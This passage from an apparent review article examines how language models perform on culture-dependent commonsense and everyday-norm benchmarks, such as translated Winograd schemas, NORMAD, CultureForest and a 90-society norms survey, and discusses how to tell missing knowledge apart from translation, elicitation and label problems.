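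The translators always kept the original correct option. Two researchers then answered every item independently, and their agreement (kappa 0.82) was far higher than in SNIC. Five commercial models averaged 88.2 per cent in English and 87.8 per cent in Estonian. Four medium-sized and large open models scored lower in Estonian than in English, by 7.5 points on the 53 culturally adapted items and 6.6 points on the ordinary ones. Because these gaps are similar, there is little evidence that the local content was especially difficult, though 53 items is a small sample and many of the changes do not affect the reasoning.

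Poor translation can also look like a problem with a country's norms. When Ojastu and colleagues used GPT-4o with a simple prompt to translate the same test, the commercial models' average fell to 81.4 per cent. The translation had changed or lost the meaning of 15 per cent of the items that were otherwise comparable.

Other translators have noticed cultural problems with these tests. *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes an Icelandic version, reports that some items were culture-specific, subjective or otherwise unsuitable for translation. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024) classed 20.6 per cent of their translations into eight African languages as culturally inappropriate, after asking evaluators whether a typical native speaker might find a sentence strange, incoherent or disrespectful. A sentence can seem strange without its correct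 answer changing, as when people find a sentence about rival music fans odd but still agree on who bought the concert ticket.

The Thai and Estonian tests therefore contain no known item whose correct answer depends on a local social norm. This is largely by design, because translators who keep the original answers have to rewrite or remove any item that would have a different answer in the new country. Such tests can measure whether a model reasons equally well in two languages, but not whether it knows the norms of both countries.

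### "This" and "that" in English and Chinese

Speakers of different languages can interpret the same reference differently. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) reports such a difference between 160 English speakers and 160 Chinese speakers. In one scene, two people stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each person and one in the middle. The participant plays one of them. Someone says to eat the fruit on "this" or "that" plate, and the participant says which fruit is left. The answer shows which plate the participant thought the speaker meant. The results table gives the share of answers that match the usual meanings, where "this" is near the speaker and "that" is near the other person.

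| Instruction | Usual meaning | English speakers | Chinese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant says "this" | Plate near participant | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| Participant says "that" | Plate near other person | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| Other person says "this" | Plate near other person | 62.5% | 86.0% |
| Other person says "that" | Plate near participant | 64.0% | 53.0% |

Chinese speakers were better at taking the other person's point of view when that person said "this", but they were split over "that". In every row, the most common answer was the same in both languages, though the share of people who gave it differed.

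Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not reproduce these differences. They often answered that all the fruit was left, which people almost never did. They may therefore have misunderstood the question rather than the words "this" and "that". When the participant's character said "that", Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the usual human answer only 10 per cent of the time in each language. Adding a matching pronoun, as in "that plate of yours", made the models' answers more like people's.

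Wang and colleagues conclude that the models show no cultural differences and tend to reason as English speakers do. Their figures suggest a weaker conclusion, because Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 answered differently in Chinese and English, though not in the way people do. The study also compares languages rather than countries, and the human differences could come from the languages themselves as well as from culture. The meaning of "that" is a convention of language, so a model could get it wrong and still know a country's social norms well.

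### A pronoun whose meaning depends on the country

A literature search found no pronoun test whose correct answer changes from one country to another. The closest study is *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* (2023), which uses a game where one player gives a clue and the other guesses which words on the board it refers to. Models predicted the players' moves better when given information about the players' backgrounds. But the game depends on what people associate with words, not on what they think others should do.

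Such a test is possible in principle. The following item is a hypothetical illustration:

> Adam and Daniel live in Germany. They went out to dinner for Adam's birthday, and he paid for both of them.

The other version replaces "Germany" with "the United States". German readers would probably take "he" to mean Adam, and American readers to mean Daniel. In Germany, guests at a restaurant birthday dinner expect the person celebrating to pay, according to Culture Trip's *Alles Gute zum Geburtstag*. An informant in the USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Treating your guests to your birthday* describes a similar custom among Russians. In the US, friends who take someone out for a birthday usually cover that person's meal, according to OPB's *Dining out with a big group?* (2024).

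Who organised the dinner also matters. OPB advises Americans who arrange their own birthday dinner not to expect their friends to pay. SmarterGerman's *birthday in germany* says that German adults organise their own celebrations and pay for their guests, whereas in the US friends often do the organising. So the countries may differ partly in who does the inviting.

If the sentence says that Daniel invited Adam, German and American readers may both expect Daniel to pay. If it says that Adam invited Daniel, Germans should still choose Adam, but Americans may be unsure, since each man might pay for himself. Leaving out the organiser makes opposite answers more likely, but the test then can't separate the norm about who invites from the norm about who pays. A careful test would include all three versions.

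These sources are also too weak to supply the correct answers, since they are popular guides and one person's account. Researchers would need to give the exact sentences to people in both countries, and should ask them who usually pays and who ought to pay. The item would be usable only if clear majorities in the two countries chose different people.

This requirement may help explain why such tests are so rare. Even an ordinary Winograd schema is hard to write, because its two sentences must differ by only a word or two, both must sound natural, and word frequency must not give away the answer. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) calls the task "substantially overconstrained". Test makers also usually remove items on which people disagree. With annotators from both Germany and the US, they might discard the birthday item as ambiguous.

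A simple score for the item would be

shift = P(Adam | Germany) − P(Adam | US),

where each P is the probability of choosing Adam when the sentence names that country. A model that always chooses the person with the birthday, or the last person named, gets a score of 0. Suppose 90 per cent of Germans and 20 per cent of Americans choose Adam, while a model does so with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The people's shift is 0.7 and the model's is 0.1, so the model shows only a seventh of the real difference. This is similar to compression. A third version that names no country would reveal the model's default.

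The test would also need controls to find out why a model fails. Researchers should swap the names in case the model associates one of them with a country. They could replace the ending with "and he blew out the candles", which should point to Adam in both countries. If the country's name changes that answer too, the model is reacting to something other than the norm about paying. Researchers would also need to check whether paraphrasing the items changes the answers and whether the model has memorised any of them.

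Researchers could ask the model directly who usually pays for a birthday dinner in Germany, to test whether it lacks this knowledge or the German sentence fails to elicit it. If the model answers correctly but still chooses Daniel in the German sentence, it has learned the custom but fails to apply it there. If it gets both wrong, missing knowledge becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers could then state the custom in the prompt to check whether the model can apply it at all.

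*The Culture Within* provides a precedent for these controls, with 9,261 scenarios that vary whether the prompt names the country, states the true norm or states a false one. The false norm tests whether a model still applies the norm it has learned when the prompt contradicts it. For the birthday item, the prompt could claim that guests in Germany always pay. If a model chose Adam without this claim but Daniel with it, the claim would have overridden a custom the model had learned.

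## Commonsense tests whose answers differ by country

A commonsense question can have different right answers in different countries, because people use local norms to fill in what a sentence leaves out. Huang and Yang (2023), in *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference*, give the example "I didn't leave a tip". In the US, where customers normally tip, the sentence suggests that the speaker was unhappy with the service, but it suggests very little in countries where tipping is optional.

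Each Thai and Estonian Winograd schema has one correct answer for everyone, but other tests have a separate answer for each country. These can show that a model does better on one country's norms than on another's, though it is harder to find out why.

### Questions with a hidden country

*FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023) contains 184 questions about food customs, mostly in the US, China, India and Japan. Each has two options, one that fits the US and one that fits another country. For example, one question asks when people drink soup during a meal. The American answer is before the main dish, and the Chinese answer is after it. Thirty-one questions give no hint of a country, 70 hint at one (for example, by mentioning Cantonese soup), and 83 name a country or a well-known city.

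The seven models in the study are all older than ChatGPT, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. When a question contained no clue to the country, six of the seven chose the American answer more than half the time. RoBERTa-large did so most often, at 90 per cent.

RoBERTa-large correctly answered all 13 questions that named the US, but only 23 per cent of the 70 that named another country. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain the result. The model kept choosing the American option even when the question named another country, which also makes its perfect score on the US questions less impressive.

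Palta wrote the questions using web searches, blogs and travel guides, and two people from each of the US, China and India checked them. The two Chinese checkers agreed on 97 per cent of the questions, but the two Indian checkers agreed on only 76 per cent. The Indian checkers differed over tipping, because tipping customs vary within India.

### One sentence with two sets of labels

Huang and Yang's dataset, CALI, has separate answers from people in the US and India. Each of its roughly 2,700 items pairs a short text with a statement. People rated how likely the statement is to be true if the text is true, and each item has at least five ratings from each country. The researchers converted the ratings into three labels (the text supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither) and took the majority label in each country.

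The researchers dropped pairs on which neither group agreed strongly, and the two countries' labels differed for about 30 per cent of the rest. They had looked for norms that differ between the US and India, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary language. They also tried 50 sentences that are ambiguous for reasons unrelated to culture, and the labels differed for only 10 per cent of them.

A few items depend on what a pronoun refers to. One text advises washing your hand and the spoon, "as you eat the rice dish with it". Americans commonly eat rice with a spoon and Indians commonly eat it with their hands, so "it" can mean either, depending on the country. References of all kinds make up only about 5 per cent of the 500 pairs that Huang and Yang used to test models.

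GPT-4 had a macro F1 of 0.80 against the American labels and 0.75 against the Indian ones. Prompting it to think like someone in India didn't help, and its score on the Indian labels fell to 0.72. To find out why, the researchers split the task into three steps:

| Step | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the American norm | 93% | 98% |
| Knows the Indian norm | 79% | 93% |
| Recognises which norm a text involves | 62% | 88% |
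| Draws the right inference once told the norm | 68% | 71% |

GPT-4 had nearly closed the gap in knowledge, at least on these 40 questions, where 5 percentage points is only two questions. It was weakest at applying a norm the prompt had already stated. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may well be better at this.

### Adding context step by step

In *NORMAD*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) varied how much the prompt reveals about the norm. Their test has 2,633 short situations based on etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner and starts eating with her left hand. The model has to answer "yes", "no" or "neutral" when asked whether this was socially acceptable. "Neutral" is correct when the situation neither follows nor breaks the norm.

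The first level of prompt names only the country, such as India. The second adds a general value, such as respect for traditional cleanliness and hygiene. The third instead gives the specific rule, which is to avoid eating with the left hand.

The best models, which are now old, were right 51 to 56 per cent of the time when given the country and 59 to 63 per cent when given the country and value. GPT-4 reached 88 per cent when given the rule, but it had an advantage because a version of GPT-4 wrote the situations. People scored 96 per cent with the rule and 92 per cent with the country and value. The 92 per cent figure comes from only 36 situations, in which students from India, China and South Korea each judged their own country, whereas the models judged all 75 countries.

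Models do better when given the rule rather than the country, but missing knowledge isn't the only reason. The rule also shows which norm matters, as does the list of norms in the robot test by Abrams and colleagues. Models also tend to accept whatever norm they are given. In *The Culture Within*, stating a false norm cut correct answers by 32 to 47 percentage points.

Some of the errors had little to do with countries. The table shows the average accuracy of five of the best models for each correct answer.

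| Correct answer | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75% | 62% | 94% |
| No | 43% | 51% | 85% |
| Neutral | 26% | 45% | 42% |

When given only the country, the models did far better if the behaviour was acceptable. Rao and colleagues suggest this reflects a general tendency to agree. Even when told the rule, the models got only 42 per cent of the neutral situations right, compared with 98 per cent for people.

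The stronger models still did better on English-speaking countries than on a group of African and Islamic ones. Larger models and better post-training improved the results, but more for English-speaking and European countries.

### Commonsense that should be the same everywhere

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, all from 2023 or earlier, on cultural commonsense about five countries.

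The first finding is that accuracy differs between countries. The researchers asked the same questions about each one, such as which side of a car the driver sits on or what colour a traditional wedding dress is. Most of these are about facts rather than norms. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

| Country | Asked in English | Asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| US | 81% | Same as English |
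| China | 85% | 89% (Chinese) |
| India | 81% | 70% (Hindi) |
| Iran | 44% | 51% (Farsi) |
| Kenya | 53% | 45% (Swahili) |

In English, models scored as well on questions about China and India as on questions about the US, so the gap isn't simply between Western countries and the rest. Shen and colleagues attribute the low scores for Iran and Kenya to less coverage of those countries in the training text, but they didn't measure that coverage.

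The second finding is that naming a country can lower a weak model's score even on general commonsense, which requires no local knowledge. The researchers took 1,000 statements that are true everywhere, such as that water freezes when cooled, and asked models whether each was true in a particular country. GPT-4 was right 87 or 88 per cent of the time whichever country they named. But the smallest Llama 2 model accepted 43 per cent of the statements for the US and 26 to 32 per cent for the other four countries.

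When asked to pick the one country where a universal statement was most likely to be true, the models collectively chose the US 6.8 times as often as Kenya. Every country was an equally good answer and the models had to choose one, so the result shows which country they associate with ordinary facts, not that they treat those facts as less true in Kenya.

Third, the models' performance depended on the language of the question. They usually did best in English, even on questions about countries where most people speak another language. GPT-3.5 averaged 69 per cent across the five countries in English and 42 per cent in Hindi.

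Some models showed the opposite result on a different task, in which they had to identify the country a sentence describes. GPT-4's accuracy for Kenya rose from 45 per cent in English to 61 per cent in Swahili. But it may have guessed Kenya because the prompt was in Swahili. When GPT-4 had to pick a country for universal statements, it chose Kenya 12 per cent of the time in English and 41 per cent in Swahili.

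### Results from 2026

The language gap has since almost disappeared in the strongest models. *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with questions about 20 countries, built from 100 templates. One template is about which action is taboo in a given situation, but many of the others are about facts such as landmarks, surnames and units of measurement. People from each country filled in the templates in English and translated the results. This produced 1,977 matched scenarios and 11,862 questions, including true-or-false versions. The table shows average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

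| Type of model | English | Local language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.4% | 81.1% | −1.3 |
| Closed, without it | 78.1% | 75.8% | −2.3 |
| Open-weight (free to download) | 60.4% | 53.6% | −6.8 |

Accuracy still differs between countries. Averaged over all models, accuracy in the local language ranged from 78 per cent for India (in Hindi) to 49 per cent for Ethiopia (in Amharic). The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, scored 97 per cent for India and 88 per cent for Ethiopia.

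In *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of exam questions from 86 countries, leading models even did better in the original language than in English. On questions whose answers depend on the country, such as speed limits and voting ages, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 76 per cent in the original language and 72 per cent in English translation. Most open-weight models did better in English. These questions test facts and rules rather than social norms, and translation may remove a clue about which country the question concerns.

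Scores depend heavily on how hard the test is, so high scores don't mean the problem is solved. On *CulturALL* (2026), a deliberately difficult test covering 51 regions, the best model answered only 44 per cent of the questions correctly.

*CultureForest* (2026) has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions. Each question is based on three norms. In one, a young man at a family gathering in Kabul wants to greet his female cousin. The norms are to gesture with the right hand, to avoid touching people of the opposite sex in such company, and never to wink at them. In the correct option, he puts his right hand on his chest and greets her in words.

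In the easy version, the model chooses from four options. In the medium version, it judges each option separately and must get all four right. In the hard version, it describes a suitable greeting itself, and a small model trained for the purpose scores the answer from −100 to 100. Fourteen leading models scored 92 to 96 per cent on the easy version but only 25 to 53 per cent on the medium one. On the hard version, they scored between 33 and 60.

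The gap between countries also seems to grow with difficulty. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its best and worst countries were 15 points apart on the easy version, 46 on the medium and 83 on the hard. But the hard scale is twice as wide as the others, so 83 points corresponds to about 41 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the gap is due to chance, since half of the countries have 74 questions or fewer. Even if a model had the same 50% chance of being right in every country, its best and worst scores would typically differ by roughly 20 to 25 points.

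Models can score low on the hard version without giving offensive advice, because the scoring penalises neutral answers. On the strictest norms, 66 per cent of GPT-5.2's answers complied with the norm, 33 per cent were neutral and 0.5 per cent broke it. An answer that suggests putting a hand on the chest but doesn't mention winking may lose points even though its advice is good.

### What a gap between countries can mean

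When a model scores lower for one country than another, it may lack knowledge of that country's norms. *CultureForest* tested this knowledge by asking models whether each norm was true and whether its opposite was false. Models did better on questions where they passed this check for most of the norms. Yet among the leading models, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy on the medium version and passed the check least often. Putting the norms in the prompt helped every model, but the models still made mistakes. As in CALI, some errors therefore come from failing to use a norm rather than from not knowing it. But this analysis compared models, not countries, so it can't show how much of the gap between, say, Afghanistan and France comes from missing knowledge.

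The questions about one country may also be harder than those about another. Shen and colleagues warn about this in their task of identifying a country from a description, where one sentence describes people who spend a lot on clothes (Americans) and another describes Ayurveda, a traditional medicine (Indian). Their main test reduces the problem by asking the same question about every country. Macaron's templates help less, because people in each country choose the details and some may choose more obscure ones. Templates also differ greatly in difficulty. Models were right 93 per cent of the time when matching a surname to a country, but only 38 per cent when counting how many of four gifts would suit a wedding. The gift question is closer to a test of norms, but a model that has learned the custom can still miscount. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) instead uses a statistical model to separate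 question difficulty from the language models' ability.

A model's weak language skills can look like ignorance of a country. Matched questions in two languages, as in *Macaron* and *INCLUDE-2.0*, help to distinguish the two. If a model also does badly on questions about Ethiopia in English, poor Amharic can't be the whole explanation. Romanou and colleagues also include questions with the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics. In the original languages, GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent on these and 73 per cent on knowledge found mainly in local sources. In English, the scores were 76 and 63 per cent, so difficulty with local languages doesn't fully explain the gap. Matched questions are an imperfect control, though. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that the language of a question also changes the cultural context of the answer.

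Finally, the labels may be wrong, or right for only part of a country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five Indian regions about everyday customs. On 132 questions, every region had a clear answer, but all five regions gave the same answer to only 52 (39 per cent). The comparison was strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Even so, a test with one answer for India would often mark a model wrong for describing what people do in another part of the country.

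Elsetohy and colleagues had three more people from each country answer every question. All three chose the same answer 91 per cent of the time for India and 89 per cent for Ethiopia, so unreliable labels are unlikely to explain a 29-point gap between those countries. The reviewers for *CultureForest* agreed even more often, but they only checked whether each option fitted the stated norm, not whether people in the country accept that norm. *CultureForest* takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website that Rao and colleagues also used, so if the website is wrong about a country, both of these tests will have the same error.

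None of these tests separates all four explanations. *Macaron* comes closest, with shared templates, matched languages and local checks on the answers, but it doesn't test separately whether a model has learned a norm and whether it can apply it. *CultureForest* tests the two separately, but it didn't ask people in each country to confirm its norms.

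## Comparisons with surveys of everyday norms

In a survey, people in each country rate the behaviour themselves, so the answers used to test a model don't depend on a website or a handful of annotators. Until recently, researchers mostly compared models with surveys of values. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Ramezani and Xu tested in 2023 whether English-language models captured differences between countries on issues such as divorce and homosexuality, and Tao and colleagues compared models with surveys of broad values in 2024. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 models on moral topics from the World Values Survey (55 countries) and a Pew survey (39 countries). The best models came close to people's answers, but the fit was worse outside the West.

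Those surveys concentrate on publicly debated issues. They don't cover whether it is acceptable to argue at a party or read a newspaper on a bus, and a model could correctly predict a country's views on divorce but get these everyday norms wrong.

### The survey and the prompts

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 90 societies. Its 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 respondents rated scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5 in a local language. The average for one scenario in one society is typically based on 54 ratings. Most of the societies are countries, but a few are territories such as Gibraltar.

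The societies with a more individualistic morality are more permissive in general, and especially about vulgar behaviour, but less permissive about behaviour that seems to have bad consequences in a particular situation. To reproduce these differences, a model has to learn more than which societies are strict.

Eriksson and colleagues asked models to imagine that people from one of these societies had rated a scenario, and to estimate the average rating. They asked five times for each society and scenario and averaged the answers. They tested GPT-5 first, and its results suggested that models underestimate the differences between societies and order societies better when the behaviour is vulgar. In April 2026 they preregistered these two hypotheses and the rules for judging them, before querying any other models. They then queried GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both hypotheses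 held for all three.

### How far apart, and in what order

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society | Average error | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

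The compression column shows that the differences the models predicted between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The cross-cultural correlations show that the models also only weakly predicted which societies are more accepting of a given scenario. But within a single society, they were good at distinguishing acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones. The negative offsets mean that the models predicted people would be somewhat stricter than they were.

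Random variation in small samples explains little of this. It exaggerates the survey's spread and weakens its correlation with other measures, but after the researchers corrected for it, compression was still only 0.47 to 0.54. The cross-cultural correlation rose to between 0.26 and 0.40 after they corrected for both this variation and inconsistency in the models' answers.

Compression and correlation are connected, and the connection changes how bad compression looks. Let s be the standard deviation of people's average ratings across societies, c the compression and r the cross-cultural correlation. If the model has the overall level right, its mean squared error across societies is

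error = s²(1 + c² − 2rc).

The squared error is smallest when c, the spread of a model's estimates relative to the true spread, equals r, the correlation between the estimates and the true ratings. A forecaster who knows little about individual societies should therefore give them similar estimates. GPT-5's average values (c = 0.49, r = 0.27) give an error of 0.98s², where s² is the true variance between societies. Giving every society the same rating would produce an error of s², so the society's name hardly improved GPT-5's estimate for a typical scenario. The same calculation gives 0.91s² for Gemini and about s² for Claude. Stretching GPT-5's estimates to the true spread without correcting their order would raise its error to 1.46s². These figures are rough because c and r vary between scenarios, and the models do better where societies differ more.

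### Why kissing is easier than talking

The cross-cultural correlation varied widely by behaviour. For GPT-5 it averaged 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of the behaviours was much the same for the other models.

The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of a scenario would see as the main problem. Across the 15 behaviours, the more often people chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", the more accurately the models ranked the societies on average (a correlation of 0.88). The link remained when the researchers allowed for how much societies differ on each scenario, and there was no similar link for inconsiderate behaviour.

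Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so the models were trained on more text about them. This effect of training exposure is plausible, since travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public but have little reason to mention talking. But the study didn't count how often texts mention these differences. A model might instead infer a country's views on kissing from something more general, such as how religious the country is, without training on text about kissing there. The study also covered only fifteen behaviours, which is too few to be sure that vulgarity is what matters.

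### The link with development

If models know less about countries that appear less often in their training text, they should make larger errors for poorer countries, which tend to publish less online. The results appear at first to support this. The researchers removed each society's average offset and compared the remaining error with the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. Across 85 societies, error tended to be smaller where the index was higher, with correlations from −0.52 to −0.77.

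Most of this link disappeared after they adjusted for two features of the survey ratings, namely how unusual a society's norms are and how widely its average ratings range across the 150 scenarios. After the adjustment, development had a small effect for GPT-5 and Gemini and no clear effect for the other two models.

The range of a society's ratings probably matters because the models exaggerate it. Within a society, their estimates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as people's ratings. This adds less error where people give very high and very low ratings, as they tend to in more developed societies. A country can therefore have a larger error because its people give more moderate ratings, even if the model has read just as much about it. The adjustment doesn't rule out an effect of exposure, because development and range have a correlation of 0.71 and the analysis can't fully separate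 their effects.

Another measure showed no Western advantage. The researchers calculated how much of a society's departure from the world average each model reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it. GPT-5 scored 0.38 for Asian societies and 0.25 for Western ones, and the other three models also scored highest for Asia. The uncertainty ranges for the two regions overlap, so the models may not really be better on Asia.

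### Other wordings, scales and respondents

The researchers checked whether the task design caused the poor results. For 30 of the scenarios, they asked directly how appropriate the behaviour is in the society, instead of asking for people's average rating. They also tried a scale from 0 to 100. Compression ranged from 0.46 to 0.55 with the direct question and from 0.41 to 0.47 with the new scale, against 0.39 to 0.46 with the original prompt. Cross-cultural correlations stayed below 0.34. The original prompt also lacked a space before each scenario, but adding one barely changed the results.

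A more serious concern is that the survey used a convenience sample. In the average society, 70 per cent of respondents were students and the average age was 28. A model might therefore describe a country's population correctly and still fail to match the survey's results.

The researchers therefore asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students in 54 societies. The cross-cultural correlation with students' ratings was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the ordinary prompt and the full sample. They also point out that students' average ratings were almost identical to the full sample's, but this is weak reassurance because most of the full sample were students.

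Better support comes from three questions about values that also appear in representative surveys. Across 70 or more societies, the two sources correlated at 0.73 for freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. The sample therefore seems to put countries in roughly the right order on values, though nobody has checked this for everyday norms. If students in different countries resemble each other more than the general populations do, the real differences between countries are larger than the survey shows, and the models compress them even more than it appears.

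### Prompts in local languages

The main prompts were in English, although people had taken the survey in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test in the language of the survey for 16 societies and 30 scenarios.

| Model | Compression, English | Compression, local language | Cross-cultural correlation, English | Cross-cultural correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
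| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.235 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.145 | 0.268 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.242 | 0.285 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.304 | 0.427 |

Every figure improved, but by different amounts. Claude's compression nearly reached 1 while its correlation hardly changed, so much of the extra spread between countries must not have matched the real differences between them. A model may use a rating scale differently in Turkish and in Chinese, which would push the two countries' estimates apart regardless of their norms.

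To test this, the researchers prompted the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages and measured how closely the estimated differences followed the real ones. Using each country's own language instead of English made no clear difference for any model.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide another test, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Only the country's name therefore distinguishes an Arabic prompt about one from an Arabic prompt about the other. None of the models reproduced the differences the survey found between the two countries, in either English or Arabic.

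The researchers can't separate missing knowledge from poor elicitation or poor calibration, but calibration can't be the whole explanation. If a model's answers were in the right order and only the differences between them were too small, the correlation would still be high, because shrinking all the numbers by the same factor doesn't change it.

Choosing between the other two is harder. The higher correlations in local languages suggest that English prompts leave some knowledge unused. Gemini and GPT-5, which reasoned before answering, also had higher correlations than the two models that apparently didn't, but the models differ in many other ways. A fairer test of elicitation would compare the same model with and without extended reasoning.

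### When the prompt names no society

The researchers also had the models rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society, to find their default norms. They then compared each model's ratings with its own estimates for the 90 societies. For three models, the closest match was the United States. For Claude it was Australia, with the United States second. The older models that Palta and Rudinger tested on food customs also leaned towards American answers.

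The models' tendency to treat the United States as typical doesn't fully explain why it was closest. When the researchers ranked the societies by how close each model's estimates were to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st.

The defaults resemble the models' own estimates of American norms more than the norms Americans reported in the survey. When societies were ranked by how close their survey ratings were to the defaults, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The distances are also small. On the five-point range, the defaults of three models were 0.11 to 0.16 points from the closest society and 0.19 to 0.23 points from the average of all 90. GPT-5.4's default was further from both, at 0.20 and 0.30 points. The models' estimates differ little between societies, so even a clearly American default isn't far from their estimates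 for other places.

### Why models still outperform most Americans

These results seem to conflict with *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), a study by some of the same researchers. The study used ratings of 555 scenarios by 555 Americans. Models estimated the average rating on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers compared how close each model and each participant came to the average.

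GPT-4.5 was closer than every participant. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were closer than at least 98 per cent of participants, or at least 96 per cent when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, as participants had to.

The models had an advantage, since they estimated an average while people gave their own opinions. Someone who thinks that reading in church is rude may know that others disagree. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because people giving such ratings are largely reporting a shared norm. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, addressed this objection by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person, partly because people often gave extreme answers.

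Both results can be true because the US study measures how well models distinguish between scenarios in one country, and the 90-society study also measures how well they distinguish between countries. In this hypothetical example, a model gives the same estimates for two countries:

| Scenario | People in country A | People in country B | Model's estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a party | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
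| Eating in a library | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Laughing at a funeral | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 |

The model is wrong by only 0.2 points on average in each country. Few individuals would come as close, because anyone with unusual views about libraries would be further from the average. But the model has learned nothing about how countries A and B differ. Its error is small because the differences between a party and a funeral are much larger than the differences between the countries.

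In some societies, however, models are further from the average than most people are. In the 90-society study, GPT-5 was closer to the average than 55 per cent of respondents in a typical society, with a range from 5 to 94 per cent across societies. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 82 per cent, with a range from 17 to 99. These figures aren't directly comparable with the US ones because the scenarios, scales and samples differ.

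The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed over time. An earlier survey had covered 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies between 2000 and 2003. When Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, Gemini got the direction of change right for 65 per cent of scenarios. The others were right for 46 to 52 per cent, worse than the 56 per cent they would have scored by always answering that norms had become more permissive.

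Even within the US, the models make some of the same mistakes. Americans rated reading in church at 6.4 out of 9, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. People may have been thinking of hymns and scripture, while the model's estimate may reflect someone reading a novel. Averaging several models helps little because their errors are correlated, at 0.29 to 0.60. Averaging many people's estimates cancels much of the error because people's errors are more varied. In the follow-up, combinations of people and models did best.

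### Norms against personal preferences

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a test in which a model must choose between following a local norm and allowing a personal preference that conflicts with it. For example, a guest at a meal in India can wait for the host to begin or start while the food is still hot. The norms come from the etiquette situations of Rao and colleagues and from a collection drawn from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the preferences.

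The six main models differed greatly. Mistral's almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it, while Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. Post-training had no consistent effect. It led Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, to allow preferences more often, and led Mistral and DeepSeek to allow them less often.

The country in the scenario shifted the models' choices by 7.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the person's age and 0.7 per cent for gender. Models favoured personal preferences over norms more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and favoured norms more often in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. A model could describe American and Indian norms equally accurately and still let personal preferences override only the American ones.

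That may be a stereotype, or it may be accurate, since countries do differ in how strictly people enforce norms. Borah and colleagues also surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, asking what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. The scenario's country was the strongest predictor of their choices too, but people agreed with each other least about scenarios in their own country. Outsiders may see a norm as more rigid than the people who live with it do, so a model that agrees with outsiders isn't necessarily right.

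The models were also poor at identifying which scenarios divide people. The highest correlation between the variation in a model's answers and the variation in people's was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. The other five models in the main comparison are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models weighed the two people's preferences in broadly similar ways. However, the survey covers only five countries and 63 scenarios, and its forced choice leaves out obvious compromises, such as asking the host whether it is all right to start.

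### Moral values in 48 countries

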